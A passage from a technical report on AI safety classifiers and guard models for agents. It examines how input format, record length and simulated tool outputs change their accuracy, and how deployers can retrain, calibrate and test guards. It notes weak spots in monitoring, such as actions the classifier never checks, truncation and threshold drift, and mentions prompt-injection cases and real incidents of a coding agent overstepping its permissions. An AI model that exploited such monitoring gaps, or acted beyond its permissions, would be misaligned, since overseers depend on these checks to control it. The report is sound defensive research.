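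### A comparison that would isolate format

A fair test would change the format and the question separately. The table gives invented recall figures for one chat guard on the same records. Every record is unsafe under both questions. A program has converted each one from a chat transcript into a JSON log, preserving all roles, values and order.

| Question | Chat transcript | JSON log |
|---|---|---|
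| Is the last message harmful? | 80% | 76% |
| Did the agent do anything unsafe? | 30% | 27% |

Changing only the format (across a row) lowers the score by 3 or 4 points, while changing only the question (down a column) lowers it by about 50. An evaluator who compared the guard's usual score on chat (80%) with its score on agent logs (27%) would see a 53-point drop and might wrongly attribute all of it to the JSON.

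The same comparison on safe records would show whether format also changes the false-positive rate. These records need more careful labeling because a record can be safe under one question and unsafe under the other. The transcript and the log also have to go into the same slot. If one goes into the reply slot and the other into the request slot, the adapter changes the question along with the format.

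ToolRosetta makes this kind of comparison for single actions, but ATBench, TS-Bench and TraceSafe don't make it for full agent records. Researchers could use their data to do so. ATBench has human-checked labels for whole runs, and TraceSafe's records are already structured data that a program could rewrite in another layout.

### Longer records

In TraceSafe, longer records were no harder to judge. Average accuracy stayed about the same for records of up to 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. Classifiers also did better on records with 15 or more steps than on those with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool definitions fill most of a short record, while longer records contain more of the agent's behaviour, which makes an abnormal step easier to find.

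The position of the altered step could also explain much of this result. Each altered record ends where the program changed it, so the problem is usually close to the end regardless of the record's length. Chen and colleagues suspect that models detect some risks more easily because those risks occur near the end. In the *LongGuard* tests, the harmful text could be anywhere, and guards missed harmful prompts most often when it was in the middle. The mix of risk types may also change with length, since some risks can occur only after a tool has returned data.

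Alfano and colleagues found the opposite trend in much longer records. They grouped passages by how much text came before them, up to more than 128,000 tokens. Probes and LLM judges detected harmful passages less well as the preceding text grew, although the team's own probe outperformed the others at every length. The passages also differed in content, and only 29 records reached 128,000 tokens, so length may not fully explain the decline.

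### Simulated and real tool outputs

Records of real attacks are scarce, and building a working computer system for each scenario is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the tool outputs. These simulated outputs can contradict earlier events in a long agent run, and a classifier trained on them might learn their style and fail on real ones.

Alfano and colleagues tested this with their cyber-misuse probe, which reads the activations of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They generated attack records with an automated red-teaming system. In some records, the agent's commands ran in an isolated container, and in others a language model invented the commands' results. For each set of test records, the table compares a probe trained on the same kind of record with one trained on the other kind. Scores are partial AUCs.

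| Tested on | Trained on the same condition | Trained on the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool outputs | 0.903 | 0.892 (simulated) |
| Simulated tool outputs | 0.947 | 0.948 (real) |
| Adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 (direct) |
| Direct requests | 0.935 | 0.934 (adversarial) |
| Records generated by Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 (DeepSeek V4.1) |
| Records generated by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.919 | 0.926 (Beam) |

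Simulated tool outputs were almost as useful as real ones for training this probe. Training on simulated outputs lowered its score on real ones by 0.012, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of 0.001. The largest loss, 0.029, came from training on records that DeepSeek had generated and testing on records from Beam.

However, the test covers only a narrow change. All the records came from one red-teaming campaign, and Alfano and colleagues passed them through Beam's own chat template, so the roles and special tokens were the same in training and testing. The result doesn't show how well the probe would work on an unfamiliar log layout.

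The probe did much worse on records from outside the campaign. Alfano and colleagues tested it on deployment data and on records from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. When trained only on campaign records, it scored 0.698 on these outside records and 0.937 on campaign records. Training on a mix of all the sources, with slightly fewer labelled passages, raised the outside score to 0.836 and lowered the campaign score only to 0.930. The same change in training data raised the outside scores of two other probe designs by 0.127 and 0.088.

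Alfano and colleagues labelled all the sources with the same policy and procedure, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the agent benchmarks. Differences in labelling criteria can't explain the low score of 0.698. Format may have contributed to it, but the sources also differ in their users, tasks and attacks.

Adding the other sources didn't remove the differences between them. With the final probe and a single threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the false-positive rate was 2.5% on the campaign's records, 6.9% on deployment data, and 19.3% on Gray Swan's records. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, however. A threshold that works for the average record can therefore flag too many harmless records from one source.

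The probe also lost its lead on short inputs. On 1,750 single cybersecurity requests with no surrounding agent record, it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3, the text monitor it had beaten by 20 points on agent records, caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. All three LLM judges in the study had a higher partial AUC than the probe on these requests at false-positive rates below 10%.

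## Ways to make a classifier less dependent on format

A deployer whose classifier fails on a new format can convert the input, retrain the classifier or replace it. Conversion takes the least effort, and it works when a program can turn the new format into one the classifier was trained on. Retraining requires the model's weights and examples in the new format. Replacement suits deployers who have neither, or who can find a classifier already trained for the new format.

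Converting inputs to the classifier's training format removes the format shift completely when it works, as with the parser that restored ToolRosetta's original JSON calls. It fails when the training format cannot represent the new information, such as a loop in a program or a series of tool outputs. Extra instructions and longer reasoning did little to help guards handle retrieved documents, and the seven standard remedies Fomin tested barely changed accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Changing the training examples has produced more promising results.

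### One case in five formats

Pham and colleagues built UniGuard's training set from 1,000 cases in four public safety datasets. They had a language model score the candidates for clarity and difficulty, then sampled across the scores to include easy and hard cases. They kept each original prompt and any reply. An uncensored version of the GLM-4.7-Flash model then wrote conversations and agent records, imitating the logs of three common agent frameworks.

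| Format | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 1,000 | 53 |
| Model reply | 496 | 130 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 275 |
| Single-agent record | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Multi-agent record | 1,994 | 1,042 |

About 70% of the examples are agent records. Half of these are safe and half unsafe, so a model can't predict the label from the format alone. But the records are new cases on a related theme, not exact conversions of the original examples.

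Pham and colleagues built UniGuard from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and writes its verdict as a word. UniGuard instead uses learned weights to combine the final-layer activations of all tokens into one vector, which a linear classifier turns into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".

### The three losses

UniGuard's training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_class + 0.3 · L_contrast + L_calibration

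Each batch contains two examples from each of 16 cases. The classification loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a prompt and an agent record come from the same case and both are unsafe. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 on the prompt and 0.30 on the record, the two losses are 0.05 and 1.20, and their average is 0.63. Training on this loss alone pushes the model to give "unsafe" a higher probability on the record, but it doesn't require the model to represent the two examples similarly.

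The contrastive loss adds that requirement. The model turns each example into a vector z of length 1, so the product of two vectors measures their similarity. For example i and a partner p with the same case and label, the loss is

L_contrast = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where the sum covers the partner and the examples from other cases or with other labels, and τ is 0.07. Suppose the unsafe record has a similarity of 0.50 to its partner prompt and 0.57 to a harmless record with the same layout. With only these two in the sum, the loss is ln(1 + e) = 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.80 and 0.30, the loss falls to 0.0008. The model then groups the record with its partner and not with the text that merely looks like it.

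The calibration loss compares c, the model's confidence in its verdict on one example, with r, the probability it gives to the correct label on the partner:

L_calibration = 0.2 · max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 · max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.65, the gap exceeds the 0.05 margin by 0.25, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125. Swapping the two values halves the loss. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more because a system may act on a confident mistake but can send an uncertain case to a reviewer.

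### Results on three benchmarks

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on ATBench and on two benchmarks that supply a policy with each case. In PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard judges whether an agent record breaks a given policy, and in DynaBench it judges whether other interactions break user-defined rules. The table gives F1 in percent and then expected calibration error in points.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
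|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B (UniGuard's base) | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 61.9 / – | 63.0 / – | 75.3 / – |
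| GPT-5.2 as judge | 66.5 / – | 81.8 / – | 76.9 / – |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

The specialised guards did best on the kind of input they were built for. PolicyGuard had the highest F1 on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on ATBench. UniGuard had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks, though it didn't have the highest F1 on any of them. It also judged chat almost as well as its base model, with an average F1 0.35 points lower across eight tests on prompts and replies.

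UniGuard's F1 of 66.4% on ATBench is the same as a guard would get by flagging every record. ATBench has 497 unsafe records out of 1,000, so that guard's F1 would be 2 × 0.497 / 1.497, or 66.4%. UniGuard may not be flagging everything, because many combinations of recall and precision give the same F1. But Pham and colleagues don't report recall or false-positive rates, so much of the rise from 9.8% could come from UniGuard flagging far more records, including safe ones.

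### How much of the gain is format invariance

Pham and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the special losses. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 |
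| All three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Ordinary training on the varied examples accounts for about 37 of the 57 points gained on ATBench, and 32 of the 45 points gained on average. The contrastive loss accounts for most of the rest. The calibration loss lowered F1 when used without the contrastive loss, and made little difference when combined with it.

Even the contrastive gain doesn't show that UniGuard can handle an unseen format, because its training data included agent records, though not in ATBench's log layout. Leaving single-agent records out of training lowered the ATBench score to 62.4, and leaving out multi-agent records lowered it to 63.1. Leaving out prompts, replies or conversations lowered it by less than half a point each. No version left out both kinds of agent record, which would have tested UniGuard on an unseen format.

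The training data also taught UniGuard what ATBench counts as unsafe. The agent records in that data cover 14 types of failure, which correspond one to one with the 14 in *AgentDoG*, the paper that introduced ATBench's first version. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning the task.

Pham and colleagues tested the effect on format more directly by comparing the model's internal vectors. For each example in a development set, they found the most similar example in a different format. The two examples came from the same case 2.7% of the time with the base model, 27.1% after training without the contrastive loss, and 39.5% after full training. So the contrastive loss brings related examples closer together across formats. But the test doesn't show whether UniGuard gives the same verdict on the same case in two formats.

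The exact choice of loss may not matter much. Pham and colleagues also tried consistency regularisation, which pushes the predicted probabilities for partner examples towards their average. The resulting classifier scored 66.4, 64.4 and 74.3 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as with the contrastive loss. Using a base model with 8 billion parameters changed each score by about a point or less. Adding policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised the score on that benchmark to 70.3 but hardly changed the other two.

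### Cases accepted without review

Pham and colleagues tested whether UniGuard's confidence can be used to decide which cases need review. They chose a confidence threshold at which UniGuard accepted at least 80% of cases in their development set, then applied it to the three benchmarks. The table gives the share of cases accepted and the F1 on those cases, both in percent.

| Benchmark | With calibration loss | Without calibration loss |
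|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73.3 / 75.0 | 34.1 / 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78.4 / 67.2 | 41.9 / 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 75.9 / 82.3 | 40.7 / 85.4 |

On ATBench, reviewers would receive 267 of 1,000 records with the calibration loss and 659 without it. The loss therefore made the workload from a threshold chosen on familiar data much more predictable. But the version without the loss had a higher F1 on the cases it accepted, partly because it accepted only the easiest. We would need to compare the two versions at the same acceptance rate to tell which is better at identifying its own mistakes.

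Deployers can also correct a guard's confidence after training. Thermometer, a small extra model that predicts how much to soften the guard's probabilities, gave an average calibration error of 10.3 points, compared with 18.5 for temperature scaling and 7.9 for the calibration loss.

### Same history, different action

UniGuard pairs examples that should get the same verdict. For StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues instead paired examples that look alike but need different verdicts. Their software generates an unsafe agent run and marks the step where the agent goes wrong. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. The software also generates a separate harmless run that uses the same tools.

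For example, a web page might tell the agent to email a customer file to a stranger. The history up to that point is identical in the safe and unsafe versions, so the guard can't use it to predict the label. The safe version also keeps the guard from treating the email tool as a sign of danger. With the number of training examples held constant, adding such safe versions raised F1 on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2.

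Zheng and colleagues first trained StepGuard on 3,000 examples with written explanations. It then classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. They next used 4,000 more examples for reinforcement learning, giving more weight to whichever class had the lower accuracy. This lowered accuracy on unsafe cases to 86.4% and raised it on safe cases to 78.4%.

Half of the 7,000 examples were single steps and half were whole records, which probably explains why StepGuard does well on both. The table gives accuracy in percent. R-Judge is another benchmark of whole agent records.

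| Guard | ATBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo steps | AgentHarm steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 61.9 | 88.7 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| TS-Guard | 56.6 | 78.6 | 91.7 | 76.2 |
| StepGuard | 71.2 | 89.2 | 95.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 65.9 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 68.8 |

StepGuard also did well on data from outside its own pipeline. On 100 hand-checked agent records from an NVIDIA dataset, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 57% for AgentDoG and 56% for TS-Guard.

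StepGuard is weakest on openly harmful requests, which were rare in its training data. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent raised F1 on AgentHarm steps by 7.8 points and lowered it on AgentDojo steps by only 0.2. None of these tests changes only the format. The best evidence on the effect of format is still StepGuard's stability in ToolRosetta, and the training pairs are only one possible reason for that stability.

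### Consistency across paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos found a way to train for consistency without any human labels. For each model reply, they generate a set of paraphrases and calculate one target score p̂ from the guard's own scores p₁ to pₙ. Training then reduces the average distance from the target:

L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. Two high scores pull the mean up to 0.45, above the other three. Pinneri and Louizos detect this skew and use the 25th percentile, 0.25, as the target instead of the mean. The loss, which is the average absolute difference between the scores and the target, is then 0.22. If a few low scores skew the set the other way, they use the 75th percentile.

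With the mean as the target, flips became rarer, but the guards' scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell. The skew-aware target generally improved both the flip rate and accuracy. In the table below, a flip means at least one paraphrase of a reply changed the verdict.

| Guard | Flip rate, before → after (%) | Accuracy on BeaverTails, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
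| Llama Guard 3-1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1-8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1-2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

These flip rates give equal weight to three groups of replies, those the guard scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, so they are not shares of all replies. In the clearly safe group, fewer than 1% of replies flipped even before training.

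The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips became rarer among clearly unsafe replies for all six guards, but more common among clearly safe replies for three of them. For the larger Granite model, the flip rate among clearly safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

The method needs no labels and trains only a small set of added weights. But Pinneri and Louizos tested it only on rewording, not on a change of interface. A deployer could apply the same loss to JSON and shell versions of a tool call. This seems a promising experiment because a program can guarantee that the two versions mean the same thing, which would avoid the errors a language model makes when it writes the variants.

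### Guards built for agent records

A deployer who can't retrain a guard may be able to replace it with one built for agents. The first AgentDoG models learned from a pool of over 100,000 synthetic agent records by ordinary fine-tuning. The best one had an F1 of 93.0 on the first version of ATBench, which has 500 records, but 71.1 on the later version, which has 1,000. GPT-5.2's F1 fell by a similar amount, from 90.7 to 71.8, so the later version is probably just harder.

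*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes successors trained on only about 1,000 records. GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each record, and a filter kept the examples most likely to teach the model to recognise risks. The table shows results on the later ATBench, in percent. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
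| Qwen3.5-0.8B, before training | 5.9 | 3 | 10.8 |
| AgentDoG 1.5-0.8B | 68.6 | 48 | 63.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 88.9 | 61 | 71.1 |
| AgentDoG 1.5-4B | 80.3 | 35 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 87.1 | 40 | 76.7 |

Training raised the smallest model's F1 by 52 points, yet it still flagged nearly half of the safe records and scored below a guard that flagged everything. We therefore can't conclude much from UniGuard's similar rise without its false-positive rate. The 4-billion-parameter model is more useful because it flags far fewer safe records than the first AgentDoG, though some of that improvement may come from its newer base model rather than the better data.

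ServiceNow trained *AprielGuard* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on about 328,000 synthetic examples of standalone text, conversations and agent runs, some with typing errors or letters replaced by symbols. Its template puts the instructions in the user's turn and the material to be judged in a separate slot, so a deployer doesn't have to present a document or an agent log as something the user said.

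AprielGuard was trained on agent runs. On ServiceNow's own benchmark of such runs, it caught 77% of unsafe cases and flagged 2% of safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 23% and flagged 5%. When AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning, it caught only 67% of unsafe cases. Training on agent runs doesn't seem to have made it less accurate elsewhere, since its average F1 on ordinary safety benchmarks was 0.88, about the same as Qwen3Guard's. The agent results are weaker evidence because ServiceNow designed both the training data and the benchmark.

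### Large general models as judges

If no suitable guard exists, a deployer can use a large general-purpose model as a judge. In ToolRosetta, format changes that badly affected most specialised guards had little effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A judge needs no training data, and a new interface requires only a new prompt. The main drawbacks are that a judge is slower and more expensive to run than a specialised guard.

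| Classifier | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 62 ms |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge | about 490 ms |
| StepGuard-4B, with explanation | 600 ms |
| Qwen2.5-14B as judge | about 880–1,160 ms |
| Two-stage cascades | about 2,800–3,000 ms |

The Llama Guard times come from *RealGuard* (2026), StepGuard's from Zheng and colleagues, and the others from *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). The inputs and test setups differed, so only the large differences are meaningful. Much of the extra time is spent generating tokens. Llama Guard 3 outputs about three per check and StepGuard about 195. But StepGuard's checks took only 7% of agents' total time on AgentDojo tasks, so half a second per tool call may be acceptable for an agent even if it would be annoying in a chat.

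*StepShield* (2026) gives prices for judges that monitor agents step by step. GPT-4.1-mini cost $0.30 per 1,000 steps, with 95% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Claude Opus 4 cost about 50 times as much and had 93% recall. A 100-step run would therefore cost about 3 cents with GPT-4.1-mini and $1.50 with Claude Opus 4. Both models are now old and current prices will differ, but the comparison shows that the most expensive judge isn't always the most accurate.

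Cost is also why many agent systems use small judges, according to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). ToolRosetta's results for the largest models may not apply to these smaller models. A cascade limits the cost but works only if the cheap first classifier's confidence is still reliable in the new format.

A judge unaffected by format can still be wrong, as GPT-5.4's false alarms on ATBench show, and its verdicts may depend on the wording of its prompt. For an interface with heavy traffic and a stable format, a small guard trained on examples from that interface is likely to be cheaper than a large judge and may well be more accurate. A large judge makes more sense where traffic is light or the format keeps changing.

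## Testing a classifier before it is used at a new interface

A deployer can find most format problems before a classifier blocks anything. The first checks take minutes and need no labels. Later checks need labelled cases in both the old and new formats, and enough of them to rule out rare but serious errors. For example, a company might already use TS-Guard to check its agent's JSON tool calls and now plan to let the agent write shell commands.

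### Recording the exact input

The first step is to log the exact string the classifier receives, after the software has added the wrapper, applied the chat template and truncated the text. If the company runs the classifier on its own servers, it can decode the final token sequence back into text, which exposes any duplicated special tokens. A hosted service may add a wrapper the company can't see, so the company can log only what it sent and check whether the service reports a plausible number of input tokens.

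The log should label every message with the right role, which is easy to get wrong when agents delegate. In Claude Code, the main agent can hand a task to a subagent, and the main agent's instruction then appears in place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that any task delegated this way looks fully authorised from inside the subagent. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the handoff, when the task is still recognisable as the main agent's choice.

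To test truncation, the company can put a distinctive word at the start, middle and end of the longest input it expects, then search the log for all three. To test the parser, it can run a few hundred real inputs and count the outputs that contain no readable verdict. It should decide in advance whether the system blocks those inputs or lets them through.

The company also needs to know which actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code's auto mode skips the check for file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project. When a user turns the mode on, it also suspends permission rules that would let any script run, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because of file edits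 that the classifier didn't check. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, but unchecked actions would be a problem on any task. If only 80% of dangerous actions reach a classifier with 90% recall, the system catches 72% of all dangerous actions.

### Writing the same cases in both formats

Next, the company takes labelled JSON calls and has a program rewrite each as a shell command, keeping the request and history fixed. As in ToolRosetta, the program should parse every command back and discard any that doesn't match the original call. The commands should look like the ones the agent will write, with the real program names and several styles of quoting, because a guard may be stable in one style but not another.

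The test also needs a placebo change, such as a trailing space or an extra tool definition. In the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 3.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's AgentDojo verdicts flipped when the call was rewritten in shell form, but about 2.8% flipped when the call stayed in JSON and the tool list gained one unused entry. Without the placebo, a deployer would have attributed all of the flips to the shell syntax, which accounted for about 0.6 percentage points.

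Demirkiran and Ernstberger settled on their cases and measurements before they ran any of the changed versions. A deployer should also set its pass mark before testing. For example, it might accept the shell interface only if recall falls by less than 2 points and the false-positive rate rises by less than 1 point. If it sets the limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones the classifier meets.

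### Comparing verdicts in pairs

Only the pairs whose verdicts differ can show a change in error rates. The table sorts these pairs for two guards on the 868 safe and 352 unsafe AgentDojo steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger published the newly blocked and newly missed counts, and the other two rows follow from their error rates.

| Change from JSON to shell | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe steps newly blocked | 196 | 17 |
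| Safe steps newly allowed | 12 | 14 |
| Unsafe steps newly caught | 26 | 1 |
| Unsafe steps newly missed | 3 | 1 |

McNemar's test asks whether the flips go mostly one way. If b cases flip in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If flips in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For TS-Guard's safe steps, the statistic is (196 − 12)² / 208, or about 163, so chance can't explain the rise in false alarms. For its unsafe steps it is 18, so the gain in recall is real too. For StepGuard's safe steps it is 0.3, a value that would be common even if there were no real shift.

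The formula is unreliable when there are fewer than about 25 flips, so the deployer should instead calculate the exact probability, treating each flip as a fair coin toss. With eight flips, a split at least as uneven as seven to one still has a 7% chance of arising by luck.

The test should run on safe and unsafe cases separately. In the first section's invented example of 200 tool calls, 24 verdicts improved and 24 got worse. McNemar's test on all 200 together would give a statistic of zero, even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts had changed. The test only detects an imbalance between the two kinds of change, so a report of the results should also state the flip rate.

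A statistically significant change can still be small. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 30 safe steps that it had previously allowed, and allowed about 8 that it had previously blocked. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 12.7 for this change, which is significant, but the false-positive rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the volume of traffic, which the test doesn't measure.

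### How many pairs are enough

The flip rate can be above zero even when a test finds no flips. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so a deployer who sees no flips can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 pairs. With 100 pairs, the true rate could still be 3%, which would mean 300 changed verdicts on 10,000 actions.

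If a few flips do appear, the limit rises and the test needs more pairs.

| Flips seen | Upper limit on the flip rate | Pairs needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

These numbers apply to safe and unsafe cases separately, so a deployer who wants to rule out a 1% flip rate on both needs at least 300 of each.

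The pairs also have to be independent, and steps from one agent run usually aren't, because they share a request and most of their history. An error in processing that history may flip many of the run's verdicts together. In the worst case, 300 steps from 30 runs count as only 30 observations, and seeing no flips rules out only flip rates above 10%.

When there are flips to analyse, the usual solution is to resample whole runs. A program draws runs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the change in the false-positive rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used this method and got an interval of 17.7 to 24.2 percentage points for the rise in TS-Guard's false-positive rate. Treating every step as independent would give about 18.3 to 24.1. The small difference suggests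 that dependence between steps in the same run mattered little here, although it could matter more in longer runs with many similar steps. McNemar's test also assumes that steps are independent, so the resampled interval is more reliable when they are strongly related.

Resampling fails when there are no flips. Gemini 3.8 Flash had none on AgentDojo in the shell form, so every resample also had none, and the published interval runs from 0.0 to 0.0. The 3/n rule gives a more realistic upper limit of about 0.9% for the 352 unsafe steps, though the limit is higher if steps from the same run are related.

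Evaluators often leave out such limits. According to *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, common ways of analysing benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

### Native cases from the new interface

Paired cases isolate the effect of format, but they contain only harms that were possible at the old interface. If the company's JSON tools could only send emails and book hotels, the rewritten shell commands will only do those things too. Real shell commands can also delete a disk, download and run a script, or copy an access key to another machine. To test whether the classifier catches these, the company needs native cases, which are real or realistic examples from the new interface.

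Native cases can't replace the pairs, because they change content and format together. If the classifier fails on the pairs, the company should consider converting the input or retraining on the new format. If it passes on the pairs but misses native attacks, the format probably isn't the cause. The policy may not cover the new harms, or the classifier may never have learned to recognise them.

Good native cases are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of its coding agent going too far, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Generated cases are easier to get, but a deployer who relied only on Anthropic's generated data leaks would have seen a miss rate of just 5.7%. The two sets cover different harms, so the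 gap doesn't show that generated cases are too easy.

Test sets built from actions that users refused also miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention after a while. Users will therefore have approved some dangerous actions, and these will be missing from the set unless someone noticed the damage later.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for native cases, especially if the classifier's developers trained on the same sources, as Fomin's held-out tests showed. The company should set aside some of its native cases until the end, because a case it has already used to choose a threshold or reword a policy will make the classifier look better than it is.

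### A day of alarms with TS-Guard

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them unsafe, and TS-Guard has the same error rates as on AgentDojo. Its false-positive rate is then 7.8% with 88% recall in JSON, and 29% with 95% recall in the shell form.

| Per day | JSON | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked (of 100) | 88 | 95 |
| Safe actions blocked (of 9,900) | about 770 | about 2,870 |
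| Total alarms | about 860 | about 2,970 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 10% | 3% |

After the move to shell commands, the classifier catches seven more unsafe actions a day and raises about 2,100 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, daily review time rises from 14 hours to 49. Reviewers would find a real problem in only one alarm out of 31, and people who see so few may start to approve everything.

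Some systems return the refusal to the agent instead of a person, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. In Claude Code, the agent sees the reason for the refusal and can try a safer approach, but the system stops and alerts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. With the same limit of 20 in total, TS-Guard's false alarms would stop an agent after about 256 harmless JSON calls on average, compared with 69 harmless shell commands.

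The absolute numbers are probably too high for ordinary traffic because AgentDojo is an attack benchmark. Its safe steps can have a planted instruction in their history, which makes them harder to recognize as safe. Anthropic's full system blocked 0.4% of real harmless calls, which would be about 40 a day here. The example is more reliable as a guide to proportions. When only 1% of actions are unsafe, the false-positive rate determines almost the whole workload, yet this change would look like an improvement in a test that reports only recall.

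### Resetting the threshold

A new threshold is enough when the general level of the scores has shifted but the classifier still ranks unsafe cases above safe ones as well as before. The company can check the ranking by calculating the AUC on the same cases in both formats. If the AUC hasn't fallen, the company can set the threshold so that the classifier flags only the tolerated share of safe cases from the new interface, then measure recall on the unsafe cases.

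Measuring a low false-positive rate precisely takes many safe cases. If 3 of 300 safe cases score above the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With 30 of 3,000, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

If the system can identify which interface an input came from, it can use a separate threshold for each interface. A single threshold can fail on mixed traffic even if the classifier scores every unsafe input above every safe one within each format. For example, if safe shell commands score around 0.6 and unsafe JSON calls around 0.5, any threshold that catches the JSON calls also blocks the safe shell commands.

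Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes on very long inputs without resetting the thresholds chosen on short ones. The attention probe then missed most attacks, but its false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 0.3% to zero, so its scores had dropped. The MultiMax probe's misses fell, but its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 7.8%. A shifted threshold would produce this trade-off between errors, but the probes may also have become worse at ranking attacks above ordinary prompts. If both errors rise at the old threshold, the ranking must have got worse.

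If a new format makes a classifier worse at scoring unsafe steps above safe ones, changing the threshold cannot fix that. TS-Guard probably has this problem as well as a shift in its scores. Assuming the scores of safe and unsafe steps follow bell curves of equal width, the published rates imply that bringing false alarms in the shell form back to 7.8% would cut recall to about 78%, ten points below its recall in JSON.

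The company then needs a different remedy, such as restoring the JSON call before the check, retraining the guard or choosing another one. It could also add a second check. Anthropic's classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, then rechecks only the flagged actions using step-by-step reasoning. The second stage cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases.

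### Running without blocking

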